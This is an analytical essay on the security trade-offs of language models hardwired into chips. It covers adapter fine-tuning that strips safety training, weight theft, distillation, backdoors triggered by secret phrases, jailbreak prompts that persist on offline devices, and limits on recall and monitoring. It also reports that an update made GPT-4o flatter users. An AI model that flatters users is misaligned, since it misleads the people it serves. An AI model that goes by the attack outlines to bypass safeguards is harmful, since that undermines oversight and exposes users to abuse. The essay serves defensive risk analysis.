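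An attack that uses an adapter could spread easily because an adapter is a small file, even though the chips themselves can't be copied like files. A rank-16 adapter for every large matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 42 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 84 megabytes, about half a per cent of the full model's size. One person could train the adapter, and everyone with the same chip and access to its adapter memory could load it.

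To train such an adapter efficiently, the attacker needs gradients, which a chip doesn't supply. For HC1, she can compute them on a GPU from the public weights of Llama 3.1 8B, ideally rounded the same way as the chip's weights. If a company hardwired a secret model instead, she would have to test adapters by trial and error or recover the weights first. Public weights also help with attacks that need no adapter. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and HC1's model is nearly identical to its public version.

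Fine-tuning can also undermine closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten training examples, submitted through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for under $0.20, compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper concludes that restricting open-weight models does not address the more basic problem, fine-tuning itself. This warning also applies to any provider that lets customers load adapters onto a hardwired chip. But the provider can test each adapter, reject it or stop accepting adapters, whereas none of these controls is possible once users have downloaded the model file.

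Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. The Singapore Consensus cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards from the training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than safeguards added after training did. The best methods for making a model forget knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. Leaving the knowledge out seems especially suitable for a hardwired chip, because an adapter has far fewer weights in which to store what is missing. This is a guess, since a small adapter might still hold enough to be dangerous.

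### Who could steal the model?

A model's weights are vulnerable to theft while it runs on a GPU. Common programs keep the weights in large, continuous blocks of the GPU's memory and read them in a predictable order, according to *CloakLM* (2026). In a rented data centre, a thief might reach them from another customer's virtual machine on the same hardware, or by recording the signals between chips. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory so that a stolen block is harder to use.

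Models on phones and laptops are easier to reach because the owner can examine the device's memory. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting parts of such a model and keeping the keys in protected hardware. This defends against thieves who try to reconstruct the encrypted parts with software or limited training, but not against someone who extracts the key or measures the device's physical signals.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) discusses ways to tie weights more closely to hardware. In one approach, slight manufacturing differences give each chip a fingerprint, and the weights work properly only on the matching chip. This would deliberately make a network depend on one device, as analog networks can by accident. The paper calls hardwiring the most radical approach and describes a chip like HC1 as a "true physical moat" around the model.

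Hardwiring does not keep HC1's weights secret, because anyone can download its model. It would give a secret model some protection, because the running copies would have no weights in memory to steal. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates that extracting weights from its proposed hardwired design would cost 25 times as much as extracting them from software storage. But a thief would need to read only one chip to get a file that anyone can copy. The developer also still has the original file on its own computers, and thieves could now target the factory too, since it receives a layout that contains the weights.

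A thief could also train a new model on the chip's answers. The IBM team trained its noise-aware models on about 20 billion tokens generated by the original models. One HC1 card could produce that many in two weeks, and if the thief owned the card, nobody would notice the unusual traffic. The IBM models started with the original weights, though, so a model trained from scratch would need far more text.

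A thief who reads the weights from a chip doesn't get the chip's speed. She would have to run the stolen model on GPUs or pay a factory to make new chips. This limits one danger raised in the essay, that someone could buy a few thousand cheap devices, hack them and use them to mass-produce disinformation. They would have to buy twice as many devices to double the output.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends developing a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store a model's weights, do all the computation inside and accept only a few kinds of request. It could protect the weights without fixing them in the wiring, so the model's owner could still update them.

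### Withdrawing a model and watching its use

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a developer can't retract an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A single surviving copy is enough to replace all the others. When a network is built into chips, a factory makes a limited number of them, and they eventually fail. If a maker sells a million devices and recovers 900,000 in a recall, 100,000 remain and their owners can't make more. If the network's weights are also public, a recall would remove only the faster hardware copies and leave the software copies in use.

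Some buyers would see the lack of a remote off switch as an advantage. In the essay's example, a country buys a million chips with a model adapted to its language and society. The seller couldn't cut off the service later, and the country couldn't use the chips for another model, such as a military one. Hardwired models differ from proposed usage controls for general-purpose AI chips, which would restrict how buyers use chips that can still run many models.

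OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's fault partly by monitoring early usage and users' feedback. A maker of offline devices would get complaints but no record of conversations. People using a medical device might prefer an offline one, because their data would never leave it.

Developers of open-weight models have tried to make up for missing logs. The Frontier Open-Weight framework suggests looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed services, checking publicly hosted modified models, and sharing incident reports. These methods would also work for hardwired devices, except that there may be no public copies to check. Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model writes. If the watermark were trained into the weights, the owner of a hardwired chip couldn't train it out, although an adapter or a second model that rewrote the text might hide it.

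### Is it safer if nobody can change the weights?

Permanent weights protect a tested model from some attacks and mistakes. An intruder who takes over the server can't replace the network with a version that misbehaves when its input contains a secret phrase, and the provider can't introduce a new fault by updating the weights. An ordinary update made GPT-4o start flattering users, but people using a chip with the previous version would never have seen that behavior.

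But the same episode is also evidence against permanence, because OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway. If it had relied on the same tests before ordering chips, the fault would have been built into the wiring. The essay likewise calls for thorough testing before a factory puts a model into millions of chips, but admits that today's tests are far from comprehensive.

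Attackers also benefit when a model stays the same. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals on one chip should work on every identical chip with the same settings, and an owner can search for such prompts offline for as long as she likes. A provider that hosts the model can block a prompt once it becomes known, but on an offline device the prompt keeps working until the owner replaces the hardware.

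Cost gives owners a reason to delay replacement. Manoj Chandra Jha, another analyst in the Network World article, notes that switching models becomes a capital expense when it requires new chips, and that an outdated model makes its chip obsolete too. A company that has just bought thousands of cards may tolerate a minor fault rather than replace them. Makers of consumer devices, however, have an incentive to encourage replacement. According to the essay, they are likely to treat an ageing model as a reason for customers to buy next year's product.

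Fixed weights make the most sense for narrow jobs, where testers can cover most of the inputs the model will receive. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester suggests fraud detection, industrial computer vision and customer service. Customer service seems riskier than the other two because the public can type anything, and OpenAI's tests missed a change in tone that became obvious within two days of general use.
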